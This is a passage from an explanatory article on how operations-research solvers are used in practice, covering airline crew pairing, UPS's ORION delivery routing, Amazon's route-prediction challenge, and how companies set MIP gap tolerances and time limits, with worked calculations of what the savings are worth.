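The solver starts with three pairings of one trip each and solves the relaxation, which allows fractions of a pairing. The solution also gives each trip a price, equal to its share of the current cost. The solver then looks for a pairing that costs less than the total price of its trips, because such a pairing would cover them more cheaply than the current plan.

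| Round | Pairings available | Cost of the relaxation (hours) | Prices of trips 1, 2, 3 | Cheaper pairings found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1; 2; 3 | 15 | 5, 5, 5 | 1+2, which costs 6 against prices of 10 |
| 2 | the same, and 1+2 | 11 | 3, 3, 5 | 1+3 and 2+3, which cost 6 against prices of 8 |
| 3 | all six | 9 | 3, 3, 3 | none |

In round 2 the solver could divide the 6 hours between trips 1 and 2 in several ways, and here it divides them evenly. In round 3 no pairing costs less than the total price of its trips, so adding a missing pairing could not lower the cost of the relaxation. This example has only six pairings, but when there are billions, the same test lets a solver stop after listing a tiny fraction of them.

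The search for cheap pairings is a shortest-path problem. The software builds a network in which each connection between flights is a link, subtracts the prices from the costs, and looks for the cheapest legal route that starts and ends at a crew base. It often has to keep several partial routes to the same airport, because the cheapest may use so many working hours that the crew can't legally take the next flight.

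The relaxation reaches 9 hours by using half of each two-trip pairing, but an airline must use a whole pairing or none of it. The solver therefore branches, as in any MIP. In one branch the same crew must fly trips 1 and 2, and in the other it must not. The best plan in either branch totals 11 hours, with one crew flying two trips and another flying one. So 11 hours is the optimum, although it is 2 hours, or 22%, more than the flying time.

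Real solvers may have to generate more pairings inside the branches, a method known as branch and price. Otherwise they can miss the best plan or fail to find any. If the solver in the example had kept only the three two-trip pairings that the relaxation used, it couldn't have covered each trip exactly once. Barnhart and colleagues therefore describe most methods for large problems as heuristic.

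Column generation is still the standard approach. In a test by Korte and Yorke-Smith on a week of 926 flights, it needed an average of 3,244 pairings, while listing pairings in advance produced 150,046. *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark for heuristics written by language models, describes commercial programs that use related methods on monthly schedules with tens of thousands of flights.

### American Airlines' TRIP

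American Airlines used an earlier method, a local search program called TRIP (trip reevaluation and improvement program). It started from a workable set of pairings, which planners could usually get by adjusting the previous month's. It then picked a few pairings, listed every legal way to cover their flights, found the cheapest by branch and bound, and repeated this on another group. Aggarwal, Saxena and colleagues (2020), in *Airline Crew Pairing Optimization Framework for Large Networks with Multiple Crew Bases*, report that by 1991 TRIP could handle groups of up to 25 flights and 100,000 pairings. It could not find improvements that required changing more flights than that at once.

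Anbil, Gelman and colleagues (1991), in *Recent Advances in Crew-Pairing Optimization at American Airlines*, put the airline's savings from this optimization at more than $20 million a year. By then, American had sold its crew-pairing program to ten other major airlines and a railroad. According to a University of Washington teaching slide, American employed more than 25,000 pilots and flight attendants, at a cost of over $1.3 billion a year, and used about 6,000 hours of processor time on crew pairing in 1989–90.

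The saving was therefore about 1.5% of crew costs. Even if all 6,000 hours of computing fell in a single year, each hour would have had to cost over $3,000 to use up that year's savings. The program was clearly worth running, but the $20 million saving is an estimate by its owner, which was also selling it, and it measures a gain over older plans. Barnhart and colleagues report that plans in the early 1990s typically cost 10% to 15% more than the flying time alone would have, so TRIP probably left much more to gain than it had saved.

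### How much is left above flying time

Researchers at American and IBM then moved from small groups of flights to the whole network. In 1992 they listed 5.5 million pairings for a problem with 800 flights and solved the relaxation over all of them, loading a few thousand at a time. Column generation later made it possible to consider all pairings without listing them.

By the time Barnhart and colleagues wrote, plans for a standard day typically cost only 1% to 2% more than the flying itself. That excess had fallen by 8 to 14 percentage points, an improvement they valued at around $50 million a year for a large airline, or about $3.6 million to $6.3 million per point. At that rate, removing the last 1% to 2% would have saved at most $4 million to $13 million a year, and probably less, because a real plan can rarely get down to flying cost. The improvement over earlier methods was therefore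 worth at least four times as much as anything a better search could still save.

Some airlines' crew pairing models can now be solved to optimality, so a better solution to the same model can't save any more. Parmentier and Meunier (2017), in *Aircraft routing and crew pairing*, did this for Air France's largest problems. Larger networks are harder. Aggarwal and colleagues worked on a US airline's schedule with over 4,200 flights, 15 crew bases and more than a billion possible pairings, and generated new pairings with a heuristic. A relaxation solved over only some of the pairings gives no valid lower bound on cost, although flying time still gives one where the airline pays crews by the hour.

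### Solving several steps together

If the crew step has little left to gain, planners can look for savings in decisions it takes as fixed, such as the timetable. Barnhart and colleagues describe tests on large fleets of an American airline in which the software could move each departure by up to 5 minutes. Pay-and-credit fell by 25% on average, and by 35% when the limit was 10 minutes. Moving a departure can make a connection legal that the old timetable missed by a few minutes.

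These percentages are shares of the excess. If the planned excess is 1% of flying time, a 25% cut is worth 0.25% of flying time, or roughly $1 million to $1.6 million a year at the values above. The chapter also gives a 10% to 40% improvement in "crew cost" from a model that plans a whole week and favours pairings that repeat from day to day. This must also be a cut in the excess, since the airline has to pay for the flying time regardless.

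The Delft study by Korte and Yorke-Smith combined crew pairing, aircraft routing and 5-minute changes to departure times for a European low-cost airline. The models' schedules used 4% to 10% fewer pairings than the airline had planned for the same flights in March 2019, and the share of duty time that crews spent flying was 0.6% to 1.5% higher.

The abstract reports the 10% and 1.5% figures for the full week of 926 flights, but the detailed results don't support that. The integrated model finished only on the one-day and two-day problems, and the version with changed departure times finished only on the one-day problem. On longer problems, they ran out of memory or exceeded 24 hours. Only the plain crew pairing model solved the full week. The gains shrank as the problem grew, so the weekly gain is probably closer to the bottom of both ranges.

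The plain model's relaxation had the same optimal value as its best whole-number plan, which proves that plan optimal. The improvement over the airline's pairings is therefore the gap between the airline's practice and the model's optimum, and some of it may reflect preferences or rules that the model leaves out. The improvement is also hard to convert into money. The airline pays fixed salaries, so fewer duties save little until it needs fewer pilots. Korte and Yorke-Smith also point out that researchers know surprisingly little about how a good set of pairings affects the rosters built from it.

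### Planned cost and flown cost

The main objection to these savings is that they are calculated from planned schedules. According to Barnhart and colleagues, pay-and-credit for a large fleet is typically below 1% of flying time in the plan but averages 4% once the schedule is flown. For smaller fleets it rises from about 3% to 8%. At $3.6 million to $6.3 million per percentage point, the 3-point increase for a large fleet would cost $11 million to $19 million a year, more than any further improvement in planning could have saved.

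Airlines guarantee crews the pay for their original schedule, so they save nothing when a disruption shortens a pairing. They may pay extra when it lengthens one, and they may also need reserve crews. Tight connections make this worse, because a crew that arrives late delays its next flight, and that flight's aircraft and passengers then delay others. Airlines can recover part of the cost by repairing the schedule better on the day, for example by rescheduling aircraft and crews together, as *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (2025) proposes for KLM.

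The increase from 1% to 4% doesn't by itself show that a planned saving disappears. If a looser plan would also have ended up 3 points above its planned cost, the tighter plan would have kept its whole advantage. Comparing large and small fleets is also inconclusive. Barnhart and colleagues consider large fleets more sensitive to disruption because they have more tight connections, but the excess rose by more points for small fleets.

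The real saving depends on whether a tighter plan loses more in operation than a looser one for the same flights. Suppose the tight plan has an excess of 0.8% on paper and 4% when flown, while the looser plan has 1.2% on paper and 3.5% when flown. The tight plan is 0.4 points cheaper on paper but costs 0.5 points more when flown, so r would be negative in the formula for yearly value.

In *Airline Crew Scheduling Under Uncertainty*, Schaefer and colleagues (2005) estimated the average cost of each crew pairing, including the effects of disruptions. They used SimAir, a simulator of an airline's daily operations built by Rosenberger, Schaefer and colleagues. They then replaced the planned costs in the ordinary crew pairing model with these estimates. On three fleets, the resulting schedules performed better in simulated operations than schedules from the usual method, which minimizes planned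 cost.

Barnhart and colleagues add that the more robust schedules had few pairings with zero excess, since a crew paid only for flying has almost no spare time between flights. The pairings that score best on the industry's measure are therefore the easiest to disrupt. However, Schaefer and colleagues treated the cost of each pairing as independent of the others, which is reasonable only if the airline responds to disruptions by holding flights until the crew and aircraft are ready. They also compared the schedules in a simulator, which may recover from disruptions less well than experienced controllers do.

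### Paying for slack on purpose

Some models treat protection against delays as a second objective. One approach that Barnhart and colleagues describe counts the flights for which another crew from the same base would be on the ground and could take over. In tests, schedules that cost only slightly more had 5 to 10 times as many such flights.

Airlines already pay for some slack. Keji Wei and Vikrant Vaze of Dartmouth College fitted a model of how airlines choose pairings to confidential schedules from several major American airlines, then simulated how delays spread. The college's *Airlines and passengers save billions through crew planning* (2018) reports their calculation that crew planning avoids 60% to 80% of crew-related delays. The release adds a rough estimate, not in the study itself, that this saves airlines and passengers up to $13 billion a year. That figure includes passengers'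 losses and covers the whole value of planning for delays, so it can't be used to estimate what better plans would add. But it suggests that part of the planned excess is deliberate. Software that removed it to get closer to flying time would show a saving in the plan but probably raise the airline's actual costs.

Air France has faced the same choice with its aircraft. About a week before departure, the airline decides which individual aircraft will fly which sequence of flights, a step called tail assignment. Aircraft of the same type can burn different amounts of fuel, so the cheapest plan keeps the efficient ones busy, with short stops between flights. But if an aircraft needs 45 minutes on the ground and has 60 scheduled, landing 40 minutes late will make it leave 25 minutes late, and later flights on its route may be delayed too.

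Airlines usually protect against delays by adding a fixed buffer to the minimum time between flights. This keeps the problem easy for a MIP solver, but it rules out some cheap plans and often leaves no way to fly every flight with the aircraft available (Baty and Parmentier, 2026, *Managing delay in tail assignment*). Baty and Parmentier instead gave the model a set of delay scenarios and a delay cost that rises more steeply as delays grow longer. The model minimizes operating cost plus the average delay cost, so it adds time only where a delay would be expensive.

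Baty and Parmentier's column generation method reached an average gap of 0.28% in a few hours on problems with up to 600 flights. Its plans balanced operating cost and delay better than those from the fixed-buffer method, even though the buffer model is much easier to solve. An airline that judged the two methods by MIP gap alone could therefore choose the worse plan. Baty and Parmentier assume that the airline can't change its routes once it has built them, so their model may overstate the cost of delays that controllers could avoid by swapping aircraft.

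## Delivery routes: what UPS saved and why it does not drive the shortest route

Like an airline that pays for slack between flights, UPS accepts plans that look worse on paper because they work better in practice. Its routing software, ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation), gives each of 55,000 American drivers an order in which to visit the day's customers. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), an account from inside the company, reports that the first version searched for the cheapest route and failed in road tests.

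### How UPS planned routes before ORION

A typical UPS driver makes 140 to 160 stops a day. Choosing the order of the stops is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of places. UPS also has to deliver certain packages within promised time windows.

From the 1970s UPS handled this with base routes. An engineer arranged all the streets in a small area into one continuous path, with the morning's streets first, and UPS kept that path for two years or more. Each day a planner divided the path among three to five vans, giving each eight to nine hours of work. Loaders filled the vans in the order of the path, so drivers could find their packages quickly. Drivers followed the path roughly and used their own judgment about timed deliveries.

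In 2003 UPS began to put this system on computers. Printed labels showed loaders which van and shelf each package belonged on, and a handheld device listed the driver's packages in base-route order. UPS estimated that by 2011 these changes were saving 85 million miles a year. Only 268 drivers were using ORION at that point, so the saving came mostly from better information, and it was almost as large as the one UPS expects from ORION.

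### The cheapest route failed on the road

The first version of the algorithm minimized the cost of a route, subject to the time windows. UPS tried writing the problem as an integer program, but solving it took too long. A driver leaves as soon as the van is full, and UPS doesn't know the final list of stops until then. The team therefore wrote a heuristic based on local search, and laboratory tests suggested that it would save money.

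The team then drove the recommended routes in a car. A simulator updated the arrival times after each stop and recalculated the route if traffic would make a delivery late. After several months of tests and improvements, the team concluded that drivers couldn't use the routes. UPS stopped testing and decided to close the project unless the team could prove its value within 12 months.

Holland and colleagues list several causes. The order of stops changed from day to day and didn't account for how the van was loaded, so drivers spent longer looking for packages. UPS normally delivers to businesses early and returns late in the day to collect from them. The algorithm often combined the delivery with the late collection, which saves a trip but isn't what the customer expects. The maps also had errors in distances, travel times and even customers' locations.

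A better solver would not have fixed these problems, because even the proven optimum of the same model would have ignored the loading order and could have scheduled business deliveries late. In the formula for yearly value, g looked promising in the laboratory, but r, the share of the saving achieved in practice, was close to zero.

### What ORION minimizes

For its second attempt, the team took one route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, corrected its map and spent months building routes by hand for many different days. UPS had been delivering packages for about a century but had few written rules for what makes a good route. The team's main discovery was that the algorithm should use the base route.

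Even a driver who follows the base route strictly will not always reach a customer at the same point in the day, because other customers drop in and out. One customer might be third on Monday and tenth on Tuesday. From past deliveries, the team worked out a normal range of positions for each customer, and the model charges a penalty for leaving that range. Such a rule is called a soft bound, because the algorithm may break it if the saving is large enough. In slightly simplified notation, the model is

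minimize Σ C_ij x_ij + Σ w W_k + Σ a_k T_k + Σ b_k E_k + Σ d_k F_k

The first sum runs over pairs of stops and the others over single stops.

| Term | What it charges for |
|---|---|
| C_ij x_ij | Travel. x_ij is 1 if the driver goes straight from stop i to stop j, and C_ij is the cost of doing so in mileage and driver time, including the time spent serving stop i. |
| w W_k | Waiting. W_k is the time the driver waits at stop k for its time window to open, and w is the cost of each unit of waiting. |
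| a_k T_k | Lateness. T_k is how far past the end of its window the driver reaches stop k. |
| b_k E_k | Coming too early in the route. E_k is the number of places by which stop k comes before its normal range. |
| d_k F_k | Coming too late in the route. F_k is the number of places by which stop k comes after its normal range. |

Suppose a customer's normal range is third to tenth, and serving the customer fourteenth would save one mile, worth $3.60. F_k is then 4. If d_k is 50 cents a place, the penalty is $2 and the algorithm makes the change. If d_k is $1.50, the penalty is $6 and the customer stays in tenth place, although the route is a mile longer. Local planners can adjust the ranges. At Christmas, when the vans are very full, a route may have to stay close to the base route so that the driver can reach the packages.

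UPS discourages left turns and zigzags in a similar way. On a street with customers on both sides, the shortest route may cross back and forth, which is dangerous in traffic. UPS trains drivers to serve one side and then the other, so the team raised the penalty for unsafe trips between pairs of stops. A shorter route can therefore have a worse objective value in the model.

UPS keeps the details of the algorithm secret, and the paper gives no values for the penalties, so an outsider can't calculate how many miles the penalties add. UPS could find out by setting the position penalties to zero and solving a sample of days again. But the difference in miles would overstate what UPS loses by keeping routes consistent, because drivers on the shorter routes would spend longer searching for packages.

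The new version won over UPS's vice president of industrial engineering in October 2007. Halfway through a demonstration ride, he asked whether UPS had spent years telling its drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it.

### Do the savings figures agree?

Holland and colleagues put the cost of developing and deploying ORION at $295 million. They expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year once all 55,000 drivers used it, by cutting 100 million miles of driving and the associated driver time. At 250 working days a year, that is 7.3 fewer miles per driver per day. FreightWaves' *UPS' ORION software doesn't defy the law of physics* gives a saving of 6 to 8 miles for a typical route.

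According to Fortune's *The shortest distance between two points* (2014), cutting one mile per driver per day would save UPS as much as $50 million a year. At that rate, cutting 7.3 miles would save $364 million, which is within the expected range.

The value of a mile is also consistent with the value of a minute. Holland and colleagues estimate that one unproductive minute per driver per day costs UPS $15 million a year, which is $1.09 a minute or about $65 an hour. The $50 million works out at $3.64 a mile. UPS expected to save 10 million gallons of fuel over the 100 million miles, or a tenth of a gallon per mile, which is about 25 cents at an assumed price of $2.50 a gallon. The remaining $3.39 would pay a driver for about three minutes. Driving a mile in that time means going about 20 miles an hour, a believable speed for a delivery van, which implies that most of the saving comes from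 drivers' time and less than a tenth from fuel.

The savings UPS had already recorded, $320 million by December 2015, allow another check. The paper lists the number of drivers using ORION each year, which rose from 21 in 2008 to 38,456 in 2015. If these are year-end figures and the number grew steadily within each year, drivers had used ORION for about 48,800 driver-years by then, and UPS had saved about $6,600 per driver-year. At that rate, UPS would save $361 million a year with 55,000 drivers.

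The agreement is limited evidence that the figures are right, because they all come from UPS. The company may well have calculated the savings by multiplying miles by a standard cost per mile, which would guarantee a match. A finance group that reports to UPS's chief financial officer and has no stake in ORION estimated and verified the benefits. This is better than an estimate from the project team, but it is not an outside audit.

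UPS had revenue of $58 billion and a net profit of $4.8 billion in 2015. The expected saving is 0.5% to 0.7% of that revenue and 6% to 8% of that profit. After tax at about a third, it would raise net profit by 4% to 6%. The saving is about 4% to 5% of the cost of drivers' time, assuming an eight-and-a-half-hour working day in which every minute costs the same.

K, the cost side of the formula, includes manual work. Correcting the data and maps and training the driver takes a team member about six days for each route. For 55,000 routes, that is 330,000 working days, or about 1,300 years of work for one person. The first estimate was 17 days per route, which made the project hard for UPS to justify. Once the project is complete, though, a single year of savings at the expected rate would exceed the $295 million.

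### Compared with drivers, not with the best route

ORION's savings are measured against routes that drivers chose themselves. Holland and colleagues report that ORION makes fewer repeat visits to the same neighbourhood and better small departures from the base route. In one example, a driver had visited each of two areas twice. ORION's route visited each area once and took a better path through a third, which cut 30 miles from the day.

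The paper gives no best bound and no gap, so we can't tell from the saving how far ORION's routes are from optimal. The algorithm combines several heuristics, including local search and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse route to escape a dead end. Fortune describes it as considering 200,000 possibilities and delivering "the optimal route" in about three seconds. A route with 120 stops has more than 10^198 possible orders, so trying 200,000 of them can't establish that one is optimal. UPS's own team writes that "some drivers can do better than ORION". It attributes some of these cases to faults in the data and others to human judgment that a computer can't copy.

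Other changes that came with ORION probably account for part of the saving. In the first test of a whole package centre, in York, Pennsylvania, overall results did not improve until the team had corrected the data and maps and trained the drivers and managers. Before using ORION, each centre had to update its time-and-motion measurements and check its base routes. Planners then used what they learned from ORION to assign packages to vans better, which brought further gains in the second year. Each centre also had to show a set level of improvement for at least two weeks before the deployment team moved on. To isolate the algorithm's contribution, UPS would have had to give some centres the better maps and training without ORION's routes.

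The effect on drivers is harder to measure. INFORMS (2016) quotes a driver from UPS's presentation for that year's Edelman Award, which ORION won. The driver went from 110 stops a day to between 115 and 118 in the same time, a rise of 5% to 7%. That is close to the saving in driver time, but UPS presumably chose a driver who liked the system. In *Meet ORION*, TDU, a reform group in the drivers' union, complains that UPS wants drivers to follow at least 85% of the recommended order and questions those who fall short or drive extra miles. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* reports that UPS encourages drivers to use their own judgment. Both accounts can be true if supervisors apply the policy strictly. An 85% target leaves room for local knowledge, but if UPS punishes every extra mile, drivers may follow bad routes they know how to improve.

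A longer search would be worth little if drivers had to wait for it. One minute of waiting costs $15 million a year and one mile is worth up to $50 million, so the extra minute would have to shorten the average route by at least 0.3 miles to break even. UPS mostly avoids the wait because ORION recalculates every van's route each minute during the roughly four hours of loading, so a route is ready when the last package is on board.

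### What UPS has reported since

The original ORION fixed the order of stops when the driver left. In an interview with the mapping company Esri, Jack Levis, who led the project, described plans for routes that would change during the day, for example when a customer asked for a pickup. UPS began to introduce this upgrade, called dynamic ORION, in the autumn of 2020. At a 2021 investor meeting, UPS said the upgrade had cut two to four miles per driver, on top of the eight cut by the original system, according to Supply Chain Dive. By then, 97% of the vans that used ORION had the upgrade.

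The extra two to four miles saved partly reflect better information, as do the savings from PJM's Perfect Dispatch. A solver run at eight in the morning can't account for a pickup that a customer requests at noon, so the extra savings don't show that the original routes were that much longer than necessary.

UPS's latest figure, from *Delivering for our planet*, which covers 2025, is 10 to 14 fewer miles per driver per day. UPS gave the same range for 2024. The two savings announced in 2021 add up to 10 to 12 miles, so UPS may have found a little more since, or the range may be imprecise. At $50 million a mile, 10 to 14 miles would be worth $500 million to $700 million a year, but the $50 million figure dates from 2014 or earlier, and the number of drivers may have changed.

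The baseline has also become harder to check. When UPS began the rollout, it could compare ORION's route with one a driver had chosen. Most of its American drivers have now used ORION for about a decade, so UPS has to estimate how they would drive without it. In June 2026, UPS described its newer AI projects in *Proof Over Promises*, where it promises AI in planning and routing but gives no new figure for ORION's savings.

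Improving the assignment of packages to vans may save more than improving the order of stops. ORION takes the assignment as given, just as crew software takes the aircraft's routes as given. Suppose two vans each deliver to one side of a town, and each also has one package for the same distant village. ORION can find the best route for each van, but both still drive to the village. Moving one package to the other van saves the second trip, which reordering the stops on either route cannot do. Holland and colleagues were already working on van assignment in 2017. They had postponed it because changing the assignment and the order of stops at once would have disrupted operations too much.

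### How close routing heuristics come to the best route

Good heuristics come very close to the optimum on routing problems with clean data. For example, Helsgaun's program was within 0.09% of the optimum after an hour on the Korean bar route, which has more than 500 times as many stops as a UPS route. If travel time is all that matters, exact methods can usually prove which order is best for a single van with 150 stops.

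Problems with many vans are harder because the software also has to decide which van serves which customer. Researchers compare methods on public test problems such as those in CVRPLIB, a library that records the best known plan for each problem and whether anyone has proved it optimal. On the library's widely used problems with 100 to 1,000 customers, the best heuristics typically get within a few tenths of a percent of the best known plans in under an hour. For problems without a proof, a better plan may exist, so the true optimality gap may be slightly larger.

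AlphaEvolve, an AI system that designs algorithms, improved FM Logistic's warehouse routes by 10.4% over a step-by-step method. The strongest heuristics leave far less room for improvement on the test problems, so a company that already uses one shouldn't expect a similar gain.

It is less clear how well the test results carry over to UPS, because ORION has three seconds, uncertain travel times, soft bounds and some groups of stops that drivers must visit in a strict order. Suppose, for illustration, that a route is 100 miles long. If ORION's routes were 0.3% longer than the best ones that meet the same rules, each driver would drive 0.3 extra miles a day, which would cost UPS up to $15 million a year. If they were 3% longer, the loss would be up to $150 million. Further work on the algorithm would be a minor matter at the first figure but would justify a large research team at the second.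 UPS could narrow the range by running an exact solver or a much longer search on a few hundred past routes, using ORION's full objective.

### Amazon's competition to copy experienced drivers

Amazon also found that drivers departed from its planned routes. In 2021 it ran the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge with MIT, and asked competitors to predict the order in which an experienced driver would visit a set of stops. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) describes the data, 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers followed in 2018 in five American metropolitan areas. Competitors trained their methods on 6,112 of the routes, and the organisers used the other 3,072 to evaluate them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Amazon Challenge Data*.

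The organisers scored each entry by how much its order of stops differed from the driver's. An identical order scored zero, the best possible result, so a faster route would lose to an exact copy of the driver's.

The competition aimed to use AI and other unconventional methods to outperform traditional optimization. It offered $175,000 in prizes and drew 2,285 participants. Cook, Held and Helsgaun, competing as Just Passing Through, won first prize with a fairly traditional method, a local search that penalized routes for breaking patterns the team had found in the drivers' routes. ORION handles its base routes in much the same way.

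Another team tried neural networks that predicted the next stop or the whole sequence. *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023) reports that these could not beat the team's travelling salesman benchmarks, and attributes this to having only about 6,000 routes to learn from. The team instead ordered the delivery zones first, then the stops within each zone. It also reversed some routes so that stops with many packages came first, all else being equal. The result is from 2021, and today's learning methods might do better on the same data.

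Later work has used the data to learn what drivers seem to want through inverse optimization, which looks for costs that would make the drivers' routes the best, or nearly so. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) applies the method to the Amazon challenge, on the view that experienced drivers know things about local conditions that a travel-time model leaves out. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) combines learned costs with simple rules. It finds that drivers tend to finish one zone before starting the next, and that a model with such rules predicts new routes better than one that learns only the cost of travel between places.

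A program that predicts drivers' routes well doesn't necessarily plan good ones. Most of these drivers followed Amazon's navigation, as the team with the neural networks points out, so their routes partly reflect Amazon's own software. The zones are also part of Amazon's sorting system, and drivers may group stops by zone because of how their packages arrive in the van. A program that copies the drivers would copy Amazon's existing methods, including any waste in them.

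*A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticizes the challenge for leaving out route cost and proposes weighing it together with drivers' preferences. In one example from the data, the driver's route takes 177 minutes of travel, and a similar route that also keeps the zones together takes 174.5 minutes, or 1.4% less. If every UPS driver saved two and a half minutes a day, UPS would gain about $37 million a year, so a company of that size has good reason to look for such routes.

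A driver on a route with 150 stops would lose this entire gain of two and a half minutes by taking one extra second at each stop to find the right package.

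## Deciding when to stop: time limits and gap tolerances in practice

UPS's software has about three seconds to put a driver's stops in order, MISO has three hours to clear the day-ahead market, and an airline can leave its crew software running overnight. In each case, someone has to decide when the software should stop, based on the value of a slightly better plan and the drawbacks of waiting for one.

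### The settings in a solver

Solvers accept two kinds of gap tolerance. A relative tolerance is a percentage of the plan's cost, and an absolute tolerance is an amount in the objective's units. The solver stops when the gap meets either one. If a plan costs $1 million, a relative tolerance of 0.1% ends the search once the incumbent and the best bound are $1,000 apart. If the plan costs $5 million, the same tolerance ends the search at a gap of $5,000, whereas an absolute tolerance of $1,000 on its own would keep the solver running.

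The table below compares the defaults. The figures come from Gurobi's *Parameter Reference*, HiGHS's *List of options*, SCIP's source code, FICO's *MIPRELSTOP* for Xpress, and Google's documentation for CP-SAT, the solver in its free OR-Tools package. CPLEX's relative tolerance comes from an old manual by ILOG, which owned the program before IBM, and its absolute tolerance from IBM's *absolute MIP gap tolerance*. Both settings still appear in IBM's *List of CPLEX parameters* for the current version.

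| Solver | Default gap tolerance | The relative gap is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 0.01% relative, 10^-10 absolute | the incumbent |
| CPLEX | 0.01% relative, 0.000001 absolute | the incumbent |
| Xpress | 0.01% relative | the incumbent or the bound, whichever is further from zero |
| SCIP | 0 for both | the incumbent or the bound, whichever is closer to zero |
| HiGHS | 0.01% relative, 0.000001 absolute | the incumbent |
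| CP-SAT | 0.0001 absolute | the incumbent, or 1 if the incumbent is smaller than 1 |

Whether the default absolute gap tolerances are negligible depends on the model's units. If costs are in millions of dollars, CP-SAT's default of 0.0001 is $100.

SCIP's gap tolerance of zero means that it runs until it has proved the solution optimal. Gurobi recommends a positive tolerance for real applications, partly because computers round numbers and a tolerance of exactly zero can cause trouble. ILOG's manual goes further, calling the pursuit of a tolerance as tight as 0.01% "wasted computation" in the many models that don't need it.

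With default settings, a solver may run for a very long time. HiGHS has no time limit by default, and SCIP's is 10^20 seconds, or about three trillion years. Besides a time limit, Gurobi's *Parameter Groups* lists limits on computing work, on the number of branches the solver examines and on the number of workable plans it finds. A user can also set a target cost, so that the solver stops at the first plan that meets it.

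Under a time limit, the result depends on how busy the computer is, so two runs on the same data can end with different plans. CPLEX therefore also offers a deterministic time limit, which counts computing work instead of seconds.

SCIP has a stall limit, off by default, which stops the search after it has examined a chosen number of branches without finding a better plan. Gurobi lists no stall limit, but users can write one, because their code can change the time limit during a run.

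Some products combine a deadline with a minimum quality. COAP, an online guide to the solver COPT, lists a separate time limit that applies only if the solver has found a workable plan, so a user can allow extra time when it hasn't. Energy Exemplar's *Performance MIP Max Relative Gap* describes a softer deadline in PLEXOS, a program that simulates power markets. A user might set a target gap of 0.1%, a limit of ten minutes and a maximum gap of 1%. The solver then stops before ten minutes if the gap reaches 0.1%, and after ten minutes as soon as the gap is 1% or less.

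### Tolerances that companies report

Companies often accept much larger gaps than the solvers' defaults. Infor's *OPT_MIPRELSTOP* describes a default of 2% in its workforce scheduling software, 200 times Gurobi's. Infor tells customers to consult the company before changing this setting, so many probably keep the default. PLEXOS ships with the usual 0.01%, but its developer, Energy Exemplar, suggests 0.1% to 1% for unit commitment.

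Other operators report only a deadline. Randall's *Optimizing the Grid* describes his consulting firm's work for a large American grid operator, which allows five minutes for the last solver run of its day-ahead market. If the run takes longer, the operator can't publish the results on schedule.

| Application | Stopping rule | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| MISO's day-ahead market | 0.1% gap | the operator |
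| Another American day-ahead market, final run | five minutes | the operator |
| California's renewable energy study | 0.05% gap, or 8,000 seconds per simulated day | the study's designers |
| Unit commitment in PLEXOS | 0.1% to 1% gap | the vendor, as advice |
| Staff scheduling with Infor | 2% gap | the vendor, as a default |
| UPS delivery routes | about three seconds | UPS |

This sample is small and lopsided. Four of the six rows concern electricity, where operators are publicly regulated and publish far more about their software than a factory or a shop would. The vendors' rows list recommended or default settings, which may differ from what customers use. The table omits airlines because the crew and aircraft studies report gaps that researchers reached, and an airline may tolerate a larger one. The table isn't enough to establish what is typical across industry, or whether runs usually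 end at the gap tolerance or the time limit. Surveying a random sample of solver customers for their settings and a month of logs could answer both questions.

The 2% tolerance for Infor's customers is 40 times the 0.05% for California's planners, but the amounts wasted may not differ by that factor. Staff schedules usually cost far less than a region's electricity, and their objectives often include penalties for things like unpopular shifts, so 2% of the objective may not be 2% of the wage bill.

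### What another minute is worth

In principle the decision is simple. The solver should continue while

r × E > c + d

E is the expected drop in the plan's cost over the next minute, r is again the share of the saving that survives in practice, c is the cost of a minute of computing, and d is the cost of delaying the plan by a minute.

The following log is invented. A warehouse company is planning a day's work that costs about $1 million.

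| Minute | Incumbent | Best bound | MIP gap | Saving per minute since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,040,000 | $988,000 | 5.0% | |
| 5 | $1,002,000 | $992,000 | 1.0% | $9,500 |
| 20 | $1,000,000 | $997,000 | 0.3% | $133 |
| 60 | $1,000,000 | $998,000 | 0.2% | $0 |

Between minutes 1 and 5 the gap narrows by $42,000, and $38,000 of that comes from a cheaper plan. Between minutes 5 and 20 it narrows by another $7,000, with $2,000 from a cheaper plan and $5,000 from a tighter bound. In the last 40 minutes the plan doesn't change. The company learns that its plan costs at most $2,000 more than the best possible one, rather than $3,000, which is reassuring but doesn't lower the day's costs.

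Suppose that computing costs $1 a minute and that 100 loaders, each paid $30 an hour, arrive at minute 5 and can't start without the plan. Each minute of solving after that costs $51. Assume that the company realises the whole saving, so r is 1. At minute 5 nobody knows what the solver will find, so the company looks at its logs from similar days. If plans became $1,500 cheaper on average between minutes 5 and 20, it should keep solving until minute 20, because those 15 minutes cost $765. If they became only $200 cheaper between minutes 20 and 60, it should stop at minute 20, because another 40 minutes would cost $2,040.

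The answer changes if the company plans the day before, because nobody is waiting. The last 40 minutes then cost $40 and bring in $200 on average. A tolerance or time limit copied from another company can therefore be wrong even if both companies have the same problem and the same solver.

The best bound also gives a limit on how long to wait, without using any history. At minute 20 the solver can save at most another $3,000, and an hour of waiting loaders costs $3,060, so waiting the full hour would lose money even if the solver found the optimum.

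A rule based only on the expected gain over the next minute can stop a solver too early, because better plans arrive at irregular intervals. The next minute may be worth almost nothing on average while the next 15 are worth $1,500. It is safer to check several horizons, such as 5, 15 and 60 minutes, and to continue if the expected gain over any of them exceeds the cost. A stall limit can also stop a solver too early. After ten minutes without improvement, a better plan may be moments away or may never come, and only past logs can show which is more common for a particular model.

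The cost of delay can also jump at a deadline. For the grid operator with the five-minute target, d is small before the deadline and very large after it, so a time limit is a better way to decide when to stop than any estimate of savings.

If late progress is mostly in the bound, a company can also change how the solver uses its time. Gurobi both searches for better plans and tries to prove that the current one is optimal, and a setting shifts the balance between the two. A company that needs a good plan at six in the morning, but not a proof, can favour the search for plans. The reported gap may then be larger even though the plan is better.

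### When a smaller gap buys nothing

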